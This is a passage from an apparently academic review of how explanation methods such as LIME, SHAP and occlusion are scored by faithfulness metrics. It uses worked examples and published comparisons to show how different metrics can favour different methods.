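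Infidelity multiplies each score by the distance that the feature moves, so the scores need to be slopes. If the loan applicant's debt, measured in thousands of pounds, moves by 10 and the evaluator enters its contribution of −0.30 without converting it to a slope, the formula gives a predicted change of 10 × (−0.30) = −3.00, which is ten times too large. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing slopes and contributions separately because they capture different aspects of the model. The problem doesn't arise when the inputs are masks, because removing a feature always changes its value by 1.

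### Testing a surrogate's predictions

Subhash and colleagues point out that nothing in comparing a surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs is specific to explanations. It uses the same measures of fit as any comparison of two functions. The commonest form of local fidelity is the weighted squared error that LIME minimises. Because its size depends on how much f varies, evaluators often report R² instead:

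R² = 1 − (Σ π_x(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²) / (Σ π_x(z) × [f(z) − f̄]²),

where the first sum is the weighted squared error over samples z from the neighbourhood, and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

For classifiers, *To trust or not to trust an explanation* measures local fidelity with the F1 score, which here compares the classes g assigns with those f assigns. A surrogate can have a perfect F1 score even if its probabilities differ from f's, as long as they fall on the same side of the threshold as f's.

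Infidelity is the mean squared error of a linear surrogate that has the scores as its slopes and passes through f(x). It compares changes in output, so it does not use an intercept. Local fidelity depends on the intercept, so a surrogate with the right slopes but the wrong intercept will score badly on it.

Local concordance tests agreement at the explained input alone:

LC = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|).

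*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced local concordance for explanations cut down to the K features shown to the user. SHAP scores add up to the model's output only if all of them are included. For the card payment, the baseline score plus both Shapley values equals the model's output of 0.80, so the local concordance is 1. With the country alone, g(x) is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the local concordance falls to 0.75.

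### What each metric reads from the explanation

The metrics use different parts of an explanation, which determines what they can score without a conversion rule.

| Metric | What it reads | What it can score directly |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Which features are in the top k | Any ranking, or a rule that names features |
| AOPC, deletion, insertion, PGI, PGU | Order of the features | Any ranking |
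| Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate | Relative sizes of the scores | Contributions |
| Infidelity | Sign and size of each score | Slopes, or contributions if the inputs are masks |
| Local fidelity | The full function, with its intercept | Surrogates |
| Local concordance | The surrogate's output at x | Surrogates |

Even a ranking involves choices. The order of slopes depends on the units, because a slope per £1,000 of income is a thousand times as large as a slope per pound. The evaluator must also decide whether to rank features by signed score or absolute size. Ranking by absolute size puts a feature that strongly lowers the output near the top. Removing that feature raises the output, which reduces comprehensiveness even though the explanation described the feature correctly.

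To test attribution scores for local fidelity, an evaluator must turn them into a function. For SHAP, *To trust or not to trust an explanation* converts each score to a slope, which is impossible when the feature's value equals its background value. If the function takes masks as inputs instead, the scores can be its coefficients unchanged, but for occlusion scores the evaluator must still choose an intercept.

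The table shows how these differences affect the scores of three explanations of the card payment. The scores use masks as inputs and, for R², LIME's weights at σ = 1. The occlusion surrogate starts from f(x).

| | Occlusion | Shapley | LIME, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for country, currency | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.18 |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
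| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infidelity, one feature removed | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Infidelity, both features removed | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| R² over the four masks | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Local concordance | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

All three explanations rank the country first, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot distinguish between them. Neither can the faithfulness estimate, because with only two features the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless the scores or the drops in output are tied. The remaining metrics do distinguish between the explanations, but they rank them in different orders.

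### When two metrics prefer opposite explanations

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in strictly opposite orders for at least one model and input. In their appendix, they use one invented model with four features to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are each rank-non-equivalent to the other two.

The model returns 20 when all four features are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Infidelity here averages over these four single removals, while the other two metrics use the top two features of each explanation.

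| Explanation | Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | First, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first. Explanation A has zero infidelity because its scores exactly equal the four single-feature effects. Explanation C scores best on comprehensiveness because the third and fourth features are largely redundant, so removing either one has little effect but removing both lowers the output by 19. A scores poorly on sufficiency for the same reason, since keeping its top two features means removing the third and fourth, which leaves an output of only 1.

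The preference under comprehensiveness also depends on k. It reverses at k = 1, where A scores 12 and C scores 2. Barr and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in their experiments.

The model in this proof is quite ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output, so an unusual model does not explain these conflicts. The proof shows that conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur. Evidence of their frequency has to come from experiments such as those of Barr and colleagues.

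### An incomplete requirement or poor instruments?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, for example whether an explanation must match the model's internal computation or only its outputs. They might share one idea that is too general to specify a test. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors.

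The team argues that the second reason fits best, and that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified" relation between an explanation and a model. An explanation is accurate only if some definite statement about the model is true, but a list of scores does not determine which statement. A reader could take the list as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that matter. Even a selection could mean that the output depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. On this view, evaluators should justify a metric by how the explanation will be used, as the team tries to do for loan-refusal notices, instead of looking for the one correct metric.

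A competing view is that at least some metrics measure faithfulness poorly. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) argues that removal and perturbation tests guarantee only certain "proxy properties" of an explanation, not faithfulness to the model's exact behaviour. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives an example with a known answer. Its model has two features, but the predicted class depends only on whether the first is above zero. An explanation that ranks the first feature higher should therefore score better, but PGI did not clearly score it better.

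The noise explains much of this. Suppose the first feature is 2 units above zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the prediction in about 3 samples out of 100,000, so PGI is practically zero whichever feature the explanation ranks first. With a standard deviation of 2, adding noise to the first feature changes the prediction in 16% of samples, while adding it to the second never does. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* objects that choosing a suitable noise width requires knowing the right explanation in advance. It also reports that PGI is unstable at large widths.

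At the narrow width, neither feature affects the prediction near x, so a gap of almost zero is a correct answer to a question about small changes. It is wrong only for someone who wants to know which feature the model uses at all, so the first complaint is a disagreement about what to measure. The second complaint, instability at large widths, looks more like a fault in the measurement, as does the error that Bhatt and his co-authors expect from sampling only some of the feature sets.

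Measurement error cannot explain why the three numbers differ in the four-feature case, because the outputs are exact and more sampling would not change them. Anyone who thinks the metrics all measure the same property would have to say which number measures it, and why the other two are poor estimates of it rather than accurate measurements of something else.

The way Shanklin and colleagues select metrics also weakens their argument for incomplete specification. They support it partly by observing that all eight metrics judge explanations by the model's outputs, but their scheme includes only metrics that do so. It excludes definitions of faithfulness based on the model's internal reasoning, such as Jacovi and Goldberg's, so the eight metrics can't show that everyone shares one idea of faithfulness. They also accept that some choices, such as the values that replace removed features, may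 belong to the definition of the target in one setting and to the measurement procedure in another.

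## Why can a metric favour one family of methods?

A model with two features is enough to make a removal metric prefer an attribution and an approximation metric prefer a surrogate. Let

f = 10 × min(x₁, 0.5) + 2x₂.

Each unit of x₂ adds 2 to the output. The other feature, x₁, adds 10 per unit until x₁ reaches 0.5 and nothing after that, much like the debt penalty in the loan example. The explained input is (1, 1), where f = 7, and the baseline is (0, 0), where f = 0.

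Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. The two effects do not interact, so occlusion and the Shapley value both give the scores (5, 2). For inputs within 0.2 of the explained one, x₁ stays above 0.5, where its exact value does not affect the output. A linear surrogate fitted to these inputs is therefore g = 5 + 2x₂, with slopes (0, 2).

An evaluator who removes each method's top-ranked feature will prefer the attribution. It ranks x₁ first, and removing x₁ lowers the output by 5. The surrogate ranks x₂ first, and removing x₂ lowers the output by 2.

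An evaluator who instead tests predictions on inputs within 0.2 of the explained input will prefer the surrogate, which makes no errors there. To get predictions from the attribution, the evaluator can start from f(x) and treat the scores as slopes, which gives 7 + 5(x₁ − 1) + 2(x₂ − 1). These predictions are off by five times the change in x₁. If the inputs are spread evenly, the average squared change is 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.0133, so the mean squared error is 25 × 0.0133 ≈ 0.33.

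Whether a removal or approximation metric favours attributions or surrogates depends partly on the inputs used to fit the surrogate. If the analyst refits the surrogate to inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each feature, its slopes become (5, 2), the same as the attribution scores.

| Explanation | Scores or slopes | Fall after removing the top feature | Mean squared error within 0.2 | Mean squared error from 0 to 1 |
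|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 5, 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Surrogate fitted within 0.2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Surrogate fitted from 0 to 1 | 5, 2 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.52 |

The refitted surrogate does as well as the attribution on the removal metric but worse close to x, so the original gap came from the neighbourhood, not from the family of methods. The slopes match the scores exactly only because x₁ stops affecting the output halfway along its range. If x₁ stopped affecting it at 0.3, the removal score would be 3 and the refitted slope 2.16, though both explanations would still rank x₁ first.

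### Each way of altering the input has its own best explanation

Infidelity makes the general reason visible, because finding the scores that minimise it is a least-squares problem. With φ as the vector of scores and I as the amount subtracted from the input, setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

and so the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity is

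φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is the formula for linear regression without an intercept, with the alterations as inputs and the changes in output as targets. The inverse exists as long as the alterations span the input space. For a given model and input, φ* depends only on the distribution of I, so the evaluator's choice of distribution determines which explanation scores best.

Yeh and colleagues write the same solution in terms of Integrated Gradients. The change in output equals I times the average slope of f between the altered input and x. With a single feature, φ* is therefore an average of those slopes, weighted by I². An alteration of size 1 gets 25 times the weight of one of size 0.2, so large alterations dominate any test that mixes the two.

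In the two-feature model, suppose the evaluator lowers one feature at a time by a fixed step.

| Size of the step | Best score for x₁ | Best score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |

The best explanation ranks x₂ first for steps below 0.625 and x₁ first for steps above it. Yeh and colleagues proved that, for models in general, the best explanation approaches the gradient as the steps shrink to zero. They also proved that when each step takes one feature all the way to the baseline, the best explanation is the occlusion score divided by the distance the feature moved.

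They give a similar result for Shapley values when the alterations remove sets of features with the probabilities of the Shapley kernel. Like KernelSHAP, this result requires the scores to add up to the change in output when all the features are removed. Without that constraint, the occlusion scores would be best for the card payment, because the only sets left to remove contain one feature each. When they ran the test with SHAP's own alterations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity, as the theory predicts.

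Yeh and colleagues also built new explanations by choosing the alterations first and then solving for φ*. For images, they removed square patches. On handwritten digits, the resulting explanation had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. On small colour photographs, the figures were 2.27, 5.78 and 16.03, in the same order. They describe this result as expected, because the new explanation minimises the quantity that the test measures. The figures confirm that the calculation works, but not that square patches are the right things to remove.

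Han and colleagues conclude that the best explanation for a given neighbourhood is the one fitted to it. They also note that, to their knowledge, LIME's implementations do not hold out any samples for testing. A surrogate scored on the same samples it was fitted to has a second advantage, because it may have overfitted to them.

### Searching for the best score directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why nobody searches directly for the explanation that scores best on a metric. If the metric measures the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no reason to run LIME or SHAP and hope for a good score. Zhou and Shah call an explanation with the best possible score the metric's solution. Occlusion already solves two metrics in their study. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, and the other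 is the rank correlation between the explanation's word scores and the effects of removing each word alone.

Their search targets comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with each metric averaged over every number of top-ranked words, from none to all. Only the order of the words matters for these metrics. But the film-review sentences in the experiment had 19 words on average, and 19 words have about 10¹⁷ possible orders, so trying them all was out of the question. The team used a beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time:

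1. Try each word as the most important one and compute its share of the metric.
2. Keep the 100 best partial rankings.
3. Extend each of them with every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until the rankings include all the words, then return the best.

The model was RoBERTa, a neural network for text, trained to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Difference (high is better) |
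|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

The search beat every established method and took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less time than LIME took. A version that kept only one partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still reached a difference of 0.697.

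LIME, a surrogate method, came second and beat SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on both removal metrics, which counts against the expectation that such metrics favour attribution methods. On text, LIME fits its surrogate to sentences with several words missing, and these metrics alter the input in the same way. Occlusion removes only one word at a time, so its scores contain no information about the effect of removing several words together.

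By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise it, so Zhou and Shah scored the search on metrics that it had not optimised. The search needed to remove 25% of the words, on average, to change the predicted class, compared with 28% for LIME and 36% for SHAP. Removing its top word alone changed the class in 25.0% of sentences, close to LIME's 25.5% and occlusion's 26.4%. These results are fairly weak reassurance, because both metrics also delete words in ranked order.

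Zhou and Shah ran a more independent test, using models known to depend on particular words. They randomised the reviews' labels and planted a sentence that gave the new label away, so an accurate model had to rely on the planted words. When only one class had a planted sentence, the planted words made up 92% of the search's top-ranked words, compared with 84% of LIME's. When both classes had one, the figures fell to 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to a mismatch with the metrics. Deleting a planted sentence makes a review typical of the other class only if that class has no planted sentences of its own. An explanation that optimises a metric therefore also has that metric's weaknesses.

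Conversely, anyone can turn an explanation method into a metric by measuring how far other explanations are from its output, and the method will then get a perfect score. Zhou and Shah call this the duality of definition and evaluation. Distance from LIME's output would favour LIME, so few people would accept it as a neutral test. Rank correlation with single-word removals favours occlusion in much the same way.

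### The same replacement values

A removal metric replaces missing features with stand-in values, and a method that uses the same values has an advantage. Suppose two explanations of the loan refusal differ only in the baseline's debt, which is £5,000 for the first and £12,000 for the second. The first ranks debt highest, while the second gives debt a score of zero and ranks income highest. If the evaluator removes debt by setting it to £5,000, removing debt changes the applicant's score by 0.30 and removing income changes it by 0.02, so the first explanation does better. If the evaluator sets debt to £12,000 instead, removing it changes nothing, while removing income still changes the score by 0.02, so the second does better.

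Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that such choices can put any of three methods on top. They trained BERT, another neural network for text, to classify film reviews, and explained its outputs with three methods that all remove words:

- Leave-one-out, which is occlusion for text, deletes a word and records the change in output.
- Marg replaces the word with the candidates that a language model considers likely in its place, and averages the outputs.
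- HEDGE keeps a group of words, replaces the rest with blank padding, and measures how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes.

The team then scored all three by the area under the curve of the model's output as it altered 20% of the words.

| How the test altered the words | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted important words (low is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
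| Replaced important words with likely ones (low is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Padded unimportant words (high is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method came first in the test that most resembled its own procedure. The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is the clearer evidence, because only the replacement changed between those tests. The padding test also switched from important words to unimportant ones, and the team designed it to suit HEDGE after HEDGE had come last on four other metrics. All three are attribution methods, so the experiment shows that this advantage can arise within one family.

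Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal metric is itself an attribution method. AOPC, for example, is the same as leave-one-out when it deletes a single word. On their view, a researcher who ranks methods by AOPC measures how similar each one is to another attribution method, without evidence that this other method is faithful. They call this a logic trap and argue that nobody should use such metrics to compare methods quantitatively.

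A similar concern applies to M4, a benchmark that tests explanation methods on photographs and film reviews. One of its metrics removes the most relevant parts of the input first. Its slides, *M4 NeurIPS2023* (2023), list LIME as the only method that works with any kind of model, while the others use gradients or the internal structure of transformer networks. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) reports that the benchmark's creators acknowledged that LIME works much like the metrics that remove parts in ranked order, and that this may skew the evaluation. A high score for LIME could mean that it describes the models better than gradients do, or only that it alone learned from inputs with missing parts.

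### Units and signs

Other advantages have nothing to do with the neighbourhood. They arise when an evaluator converts an explanation into the form that the metric needs.

Treating slopes as contributions is one such error. Suppose f = 3a + b, with a = 1, b = 10 and a baseline of zeros. A linear surrogate has slopes of 3 and 1 and reproduces this model exactly. But an evaluator who ranks the features by slope will remove a first, which lowers the output by only 3. The attribution scores are 3 and 10, so they rank b first, and removing it lowers the output by 10. Multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the same scores as the attribution method. Yeh and colleagues avoided the problem by running separate comparisons, with a noisy baseline for slopes and square patches for contributions.

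When a feature counts against the output, the ranking that scores best can depend on how the metric treats signs. Suppose one word adds 4 to a score and another subtracts 6. If only the top-ranked word is removed, comprehensiveness is −6 when words are ranked by absolute size and 4 when they are ranked by signed value. A metric that uses the absolute change gives 6 and 4, so it favours ranking by absolute size.

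The gradient probably does poorly in Zhou and Shah's table partly because they score each word only by the gradient's overall size, which cannot separate words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) leaves gradients out of its removal tests on images because they are not designed to highlight supportive features.

A method's score can also depend on whether the test counts signs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared explanations with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model. For a simple linear classifier that used those features, SHAP had a correlation of 0.26 on a test of the features' importance, which ignores signs, but −0.05 on a test of their direction, which counts them. The classifier's own weights reached 0.41 on direction. This may be because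 a feature's SHAP value changes sign when the feature moves from above its average to below it, whereas its weight keeps the same sign. The weight would then better predict the effect of increasing the feature.

### Missing features and missing intercepts

LIME usually reports only a few features, but many metrics need scores for all of them. Take an additive model with five features whose removal lowers the output by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A surrogate limited to two features gives the first two their correct scores and leaves the others at zero, so a deletion test must remove the last three in an arbitrary order. If that order is random, the average fall over the whole curve is 8.83, compared with 9.17 for the full ranking. An approximation test penalises the short list more heavily. If the evaluator removes all five features, the predicted fall from the two reported scores is 9, but the actual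 fall is 15.

The user asked for a short explanation, and the metrics treat its shortness as an error, so neither result shows that the surrogate described its two features badly. *Is your explanation stable?* avoids this problem by leaving LIME out of the same image tests, on the grounds that LIME's map only marks each part of the image as important or not.

The intercept can matter as much as the slopes. In the two-feature model, the surrogate fitted from 0 to 1 is

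g = 1.25 + 5x₁ + 2x₂.

The surrogate has the lowest error over that range of any linear function, but at the explained input it predicts 8.25 instead of 7. This gap is large enough to give it a local concordance of zero. The attribution starts from f(x), so it scores a perfect 1. Lowering the intercept until the surrogate passes through f(x) would fix this but raise the mean squared error over the range from 0.52 to 2.08. Refitting the slopes under the same constraint would limit that error to 0.74 but distort the slopes.

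Infidelity imposes this constraint because it measures only changes from x. If the alterations move both features to values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the scores with the lowest infidelity are 3.93 for x₁ and 0.93 for x₂. This best-scoring explanation gives x₂ less than half its true effect, which is perfectly linear at 2 per unit, because both scores have to make up for the missing intercept.

Using completeness as a metric can give attributions a similar advantage. Sarpong and Commey point out that the completeness of Integrated Gradients is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a dataset. Testing on more data therefore cannot change the result for Integrated Gradients or exact Shapley values, and the test counts against a surrogate that was not designed to satisfy completeness.

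### Tests of stability and human agreement

Ju and colleagues describe two further logic traps in tests that do not measure changes in the model's output. Many researchers check whether an explanation stays the same when they reword the input slightly and the model's prediction does not change. But the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way.

To demonstrate this, the team built a model that first selects about 20% of the words in a review and then classifies the review from those words alone, so anyone can see which words it used. They searched for synonym replacements that would change the selection but not the predicted class. The old and new selections had no words in common in 31.8% of the reviews when 10% of the words were replaced, and in 50.5% when 20% were replaced. For those reviews, a faithful explanation would have to change completely, which would lower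 its score on a stability test.

Stability tests favour methods that average over a wide neighbourhood. At the extreme, as Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable but gives the user no information. But averaging can also make an explanation more faithful. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image cut the explanation's sensitivity to small changes from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

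Comparing explanations with human annotations can also mislead. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer in 64% of cases. People would mark the question as essential, so a comparison with their marks would penalise an explanation that correctly gave it little weight.

### When the advantage is deserved

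A metric can resemble a method without being biased towards it. If a user wants to know how removing a word changes the output, deleting words is the right test, and a method that computes those changes directly should score best.

An experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports this reply. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two models, one that relied on the image and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say which half each model used. They answered correctly 88% of the time when the explanation had been computed by minimising infidelity for the removal of either half, compared with 47% to 53% for three gradient-based explanations. The test favoured the first explanation because removing a half shows whether the model used it, which is what the participants had to judge. With only 16 participants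 and two possible answers, the experiment is weak evidence about more complicated questions.

Shanklin and colleagues support the reply on more general grounds. They hold that a metric has to be justified by the explanation's use. They apply this view to a procedure from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values to choose the reasons given to a refused applicant. Shanklin and colleagues construct a version of faithfulness correlation on which the procedure's choice always gets the top score. Because this result holds by construction, it is not evidence for the procedure, and it remains open whether applicants need what the metric tests.

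In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise the score by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever the other factors. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. A metric based on single replacements would therefore rate a notice that names credit history and credit use higher, and it would be the better metric for an applicant looking for a mistake in her file. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, replacing one changes nothing, so a notice based on this metric would mention neither.

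Ju and colleagues agree with Zhou and Shah that a metric contains a definition of a good explanation, but the two groups disagree about what to do next. Ju and colleagues want researchers to stop ranking methods by removal metrics, because nobody can show that one way of altering the input is the faithful one. Zhou and Shah recommend their search to practitioners, and propose that researchers judge explanations by whether they bring a measurable benefit in practice. The reply weakens the case for abandoning the metrics altogether, because nobody has to prove that deletion is the faithful alteration in general if the user wants to know about deletion.

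This reply does not excuse every advantage. Although the intended use can justify a choice of baseline or neighbourhood, it cannot justify ranking slopes as if they were contributions, or removing features in an arbitrary order because the explanation was short. The evaluator must also settle the use before choosing the metric. Otherwise, someone who tries several alterations and reports the one that suits a favoured method, as Ju and colleagues did deliberately for HEDGE, can always describe afterwards a user who would have wanted that test.

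Even a well-chosen metric supports only the claim it tests. In the two-feature model, a user considering lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 should rely on the narrow surrogate, which correctly predicts no change in the model's output. A user who wants to know how much x₁ contributed relative to a value of zero should rely on the attribution's score of 5. A paper that called either explanation "more faithful" without stating which input change it tested would mislead one of these users.

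## What have direct comparisons found?

Neither attributions nor surrogates consistently perform better in published comparisons, and the winner within a single study often depends on the metric. Most of these studies compare LIME with a version of SHAP. To interpret a result, we need to know how each method was set up and whether it altered the input in the same way as the metric.

### LIME against SHAP in 2021

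*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) includes a worked example comparing LIME and SHAP on one person's prediction. A random forest of 50 trees used ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. It gave this person a probability of 0.72. LIME used 5,000 samples. SHAP was also allowed 5,000, more than enough to cover all 1,024 masks of the ten features. Both explanations kept only their top four features.

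| Metric (higher is better) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |

Each method scored best on the metric closest to its own design. The samples for the local fidelity test came from LIME's neighbourhood, which the paper warns may favour methods like LIME. SHAP's local concordance would have been perfect with all ten features, but with only its top four, the surrogate's output was 0.67, an error of 0.05.

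SHAP's low fidelity may also be partly due to converting scores to slopes, which divides each score by the feature's distance from its background value. A feature close to that value can still have a sizeable score if it interacts with other features, and dividing by the small distance then produces a very steep slope.

A third metric, prescriptivity, tests whether the explanation helps someone change the model's decision. It finds the nearest input that the surrogate places on the boundary between the two classes, then checks how close the model's output is to the boundary there. SHAP did better than LIME on this test, despite its lower local fidelity.

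The paper illustrates the metric with an invented patient whose predicted heart risk was 0.81. Changing the three features that SHAP ranked highest brought the model's output to about 0.49, very close to the 0.50 boundary. But one of those changes lowered her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. She was also chosen as the example because the method worked well for her.

In tests on 100 people from the caffeine data with six kinds of model, SHAP generally had higher local concordance and gave more repeatable explanations. LIME did better on local fidelity when explanations were short, but both methods had very poor local fidelity for neural networks and support vector machines, so measuring fidelity in LIME's own neighbourhood did not guarantee LIME a good score.

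SHAP's advantages also depended on the small number of features. On three other datasets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, the software sampled masks instead of trying them all. SHAP's explanations then varied between runs, and its local concordance was limited.

### The same methods under zeroing and noise

Han and colleagues tested more directly whether the way of altering the input determines which method performs best. They kept the methods, models and inputs the same and varied only how they altered the inputs. They used the life-expectancy data and 9,871 home-equity credit applications, each with 24 features. For the credit applications, the model predicts whether the applicant will avoid falling 90 days behind on payments.

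The comparison used 100 test inputs from each dataset. For each input, the features that an explanation ranked highest or lowest were either set to zero or altered by adding normally distributed noise, and the absolute change in the model's output was recorded. A larger change is better when the top features are altered, and a smaller change is better when the bottom features are altered.

On the life-expectancy network, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the test replaced the lowest-ranked features with zeros. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise to those features. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with the top-ranked features, on the credit data, and for other models.

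LIME, a surrogate method, was among the better performers, along with KernelSHAP and occlusion, so the difference in performance was not simply between the two families. The seven methods tested did not include C-LIME, which fits a surrogate to noisy inputs, so the results don't show how such a surrogate would have compared with SmoothGrad.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the neighbourhood from the effect of the scores' units. In the linear model f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, ranking features by weight puts a first. That order is wrong if the test sets features to zero, because this changes the output by 3 for a and by 10 for b. It is right if the test adds the same amount of noise to each feature, because noise in a moves the output three times as much. The neighbourhood can't explain this difference, since a linear surrogate fits the model perfectly in any neighbourhood.

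### Removal and approximation on search rankings

*Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, by Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, reports both a removal metric and an approximation metric for the same explanations. LambdaMART combines many decision trees to score documents by their relevance to a search query. The researchers trained it on three public datasets with 46, 137 and 699 features, and explained its scores for the documents returned by about 100 queries per dataset.

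The methods included LIME, KernelSHAP and two surrogate methods designed for search rankings, LIRME and EXS. LIRME is a version of LIME that uses bins. EXS fits a linear classifier instead of a regression, and the version in the table below labels its samples by their rank. The main attribution method was local permutation importance, which replaces each feature in turn with every other value it takes in the dataset and averages the absolute changes in output. The sampling-based methods used 3,000 to 5,000 samples, depending on the dataset.

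The removal metric, called Validity, replaces the top 10% to 50% of the features with their averages and measures the area under the resulting curve. The paper's version of infidelity replaces the top 20% with averages and measures a squared error. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

| Method | Validity: MQ2008 | Validity: Web10K | Validity: Yahoo | Infidelity: MQ2008 | Infidelity: Web10K | Infidelity: Yahoo |
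|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | **11.07** | **0.07** | **0** | 3.97 | 0.16 | 3.70 |
| KernelSHAP | 33.21 | 3.77 | 7.10 | 4.53 | 1.02 | 5.69 |
| LIME | 39.78 | 16.77 | 3.83 | 3.57 | 1.63 | 5.29 |
| LIRME | 42.77 | 14.11 | 5.04 | 3.28 | **0.11** | 3.38 |
| EXS, rank version | 67.69 | 135.04 | 15.85 | **2.96** | 0.75 | **2.11** |
| Random scores | 119.29 | 109.22 | 62.95 | 7.76 | 0.83 | 7.37 |

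Permutation importance had the best Validity on all three datasets, and a surrogate method had the best infidelity on all three. On MQ2008 and Yahoo, the rank version of EXS had the best infidelity but the worst Validity of any real method.

The infidelity figures are unreliable, which weakens the evidence that removal metrics favour attributions and approximation metrics favour surrogates. The paper's version of infidelity multiplies each score by the feature's new value, whereas Yeh and his co-authors' original definition multiplies it by the amount the feature changed. Suppose f = 2x and the test moves x from 3 to its average of 1. The output falls by 4, but under the paper's definition the correct slope of 2 gives a predicted fall of 2 × 1 = 2, and a wrong slope of 4 would get a perfect score. On Web10K, random scores also had lower infidelity than LIME and KernelSHAP.

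Fidelity, another of the study's metrics, has a similar problem. The paper defines it as a mean squared error but counts larger values as better. Random scores came first on MQ2008 and Yahoo, possibly because the metric rewards large errors. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised by this result and called for more research on the metric.

The removal results are more trustworthy, although permutation importance resembles the removal test because both replace features with values from the dataset. A surrogate did best in one removal comparison. When the test removed the features at the bottom of each ranking, LIME did best on Yahoo, KernelSHAP on MQ2008 and permutation importance on Web10K.

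The team also compared the scores with the number of times each feature appeared on a document's paths through the trees, a check that alters no inputs. The highest rank correlation was KernelSHAP's on MQ2008 (0.57) and permutation importance's on Web10K (0.53) and Yahoo (0.58). This is only rough support for the removal results, because a feature can appear often on these paths and still have little effect on the output.

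### Thirty-two tabular datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (also called occlusion) on 32 classification datasets. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, a model built from many small decision trees. They explained up to five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong.

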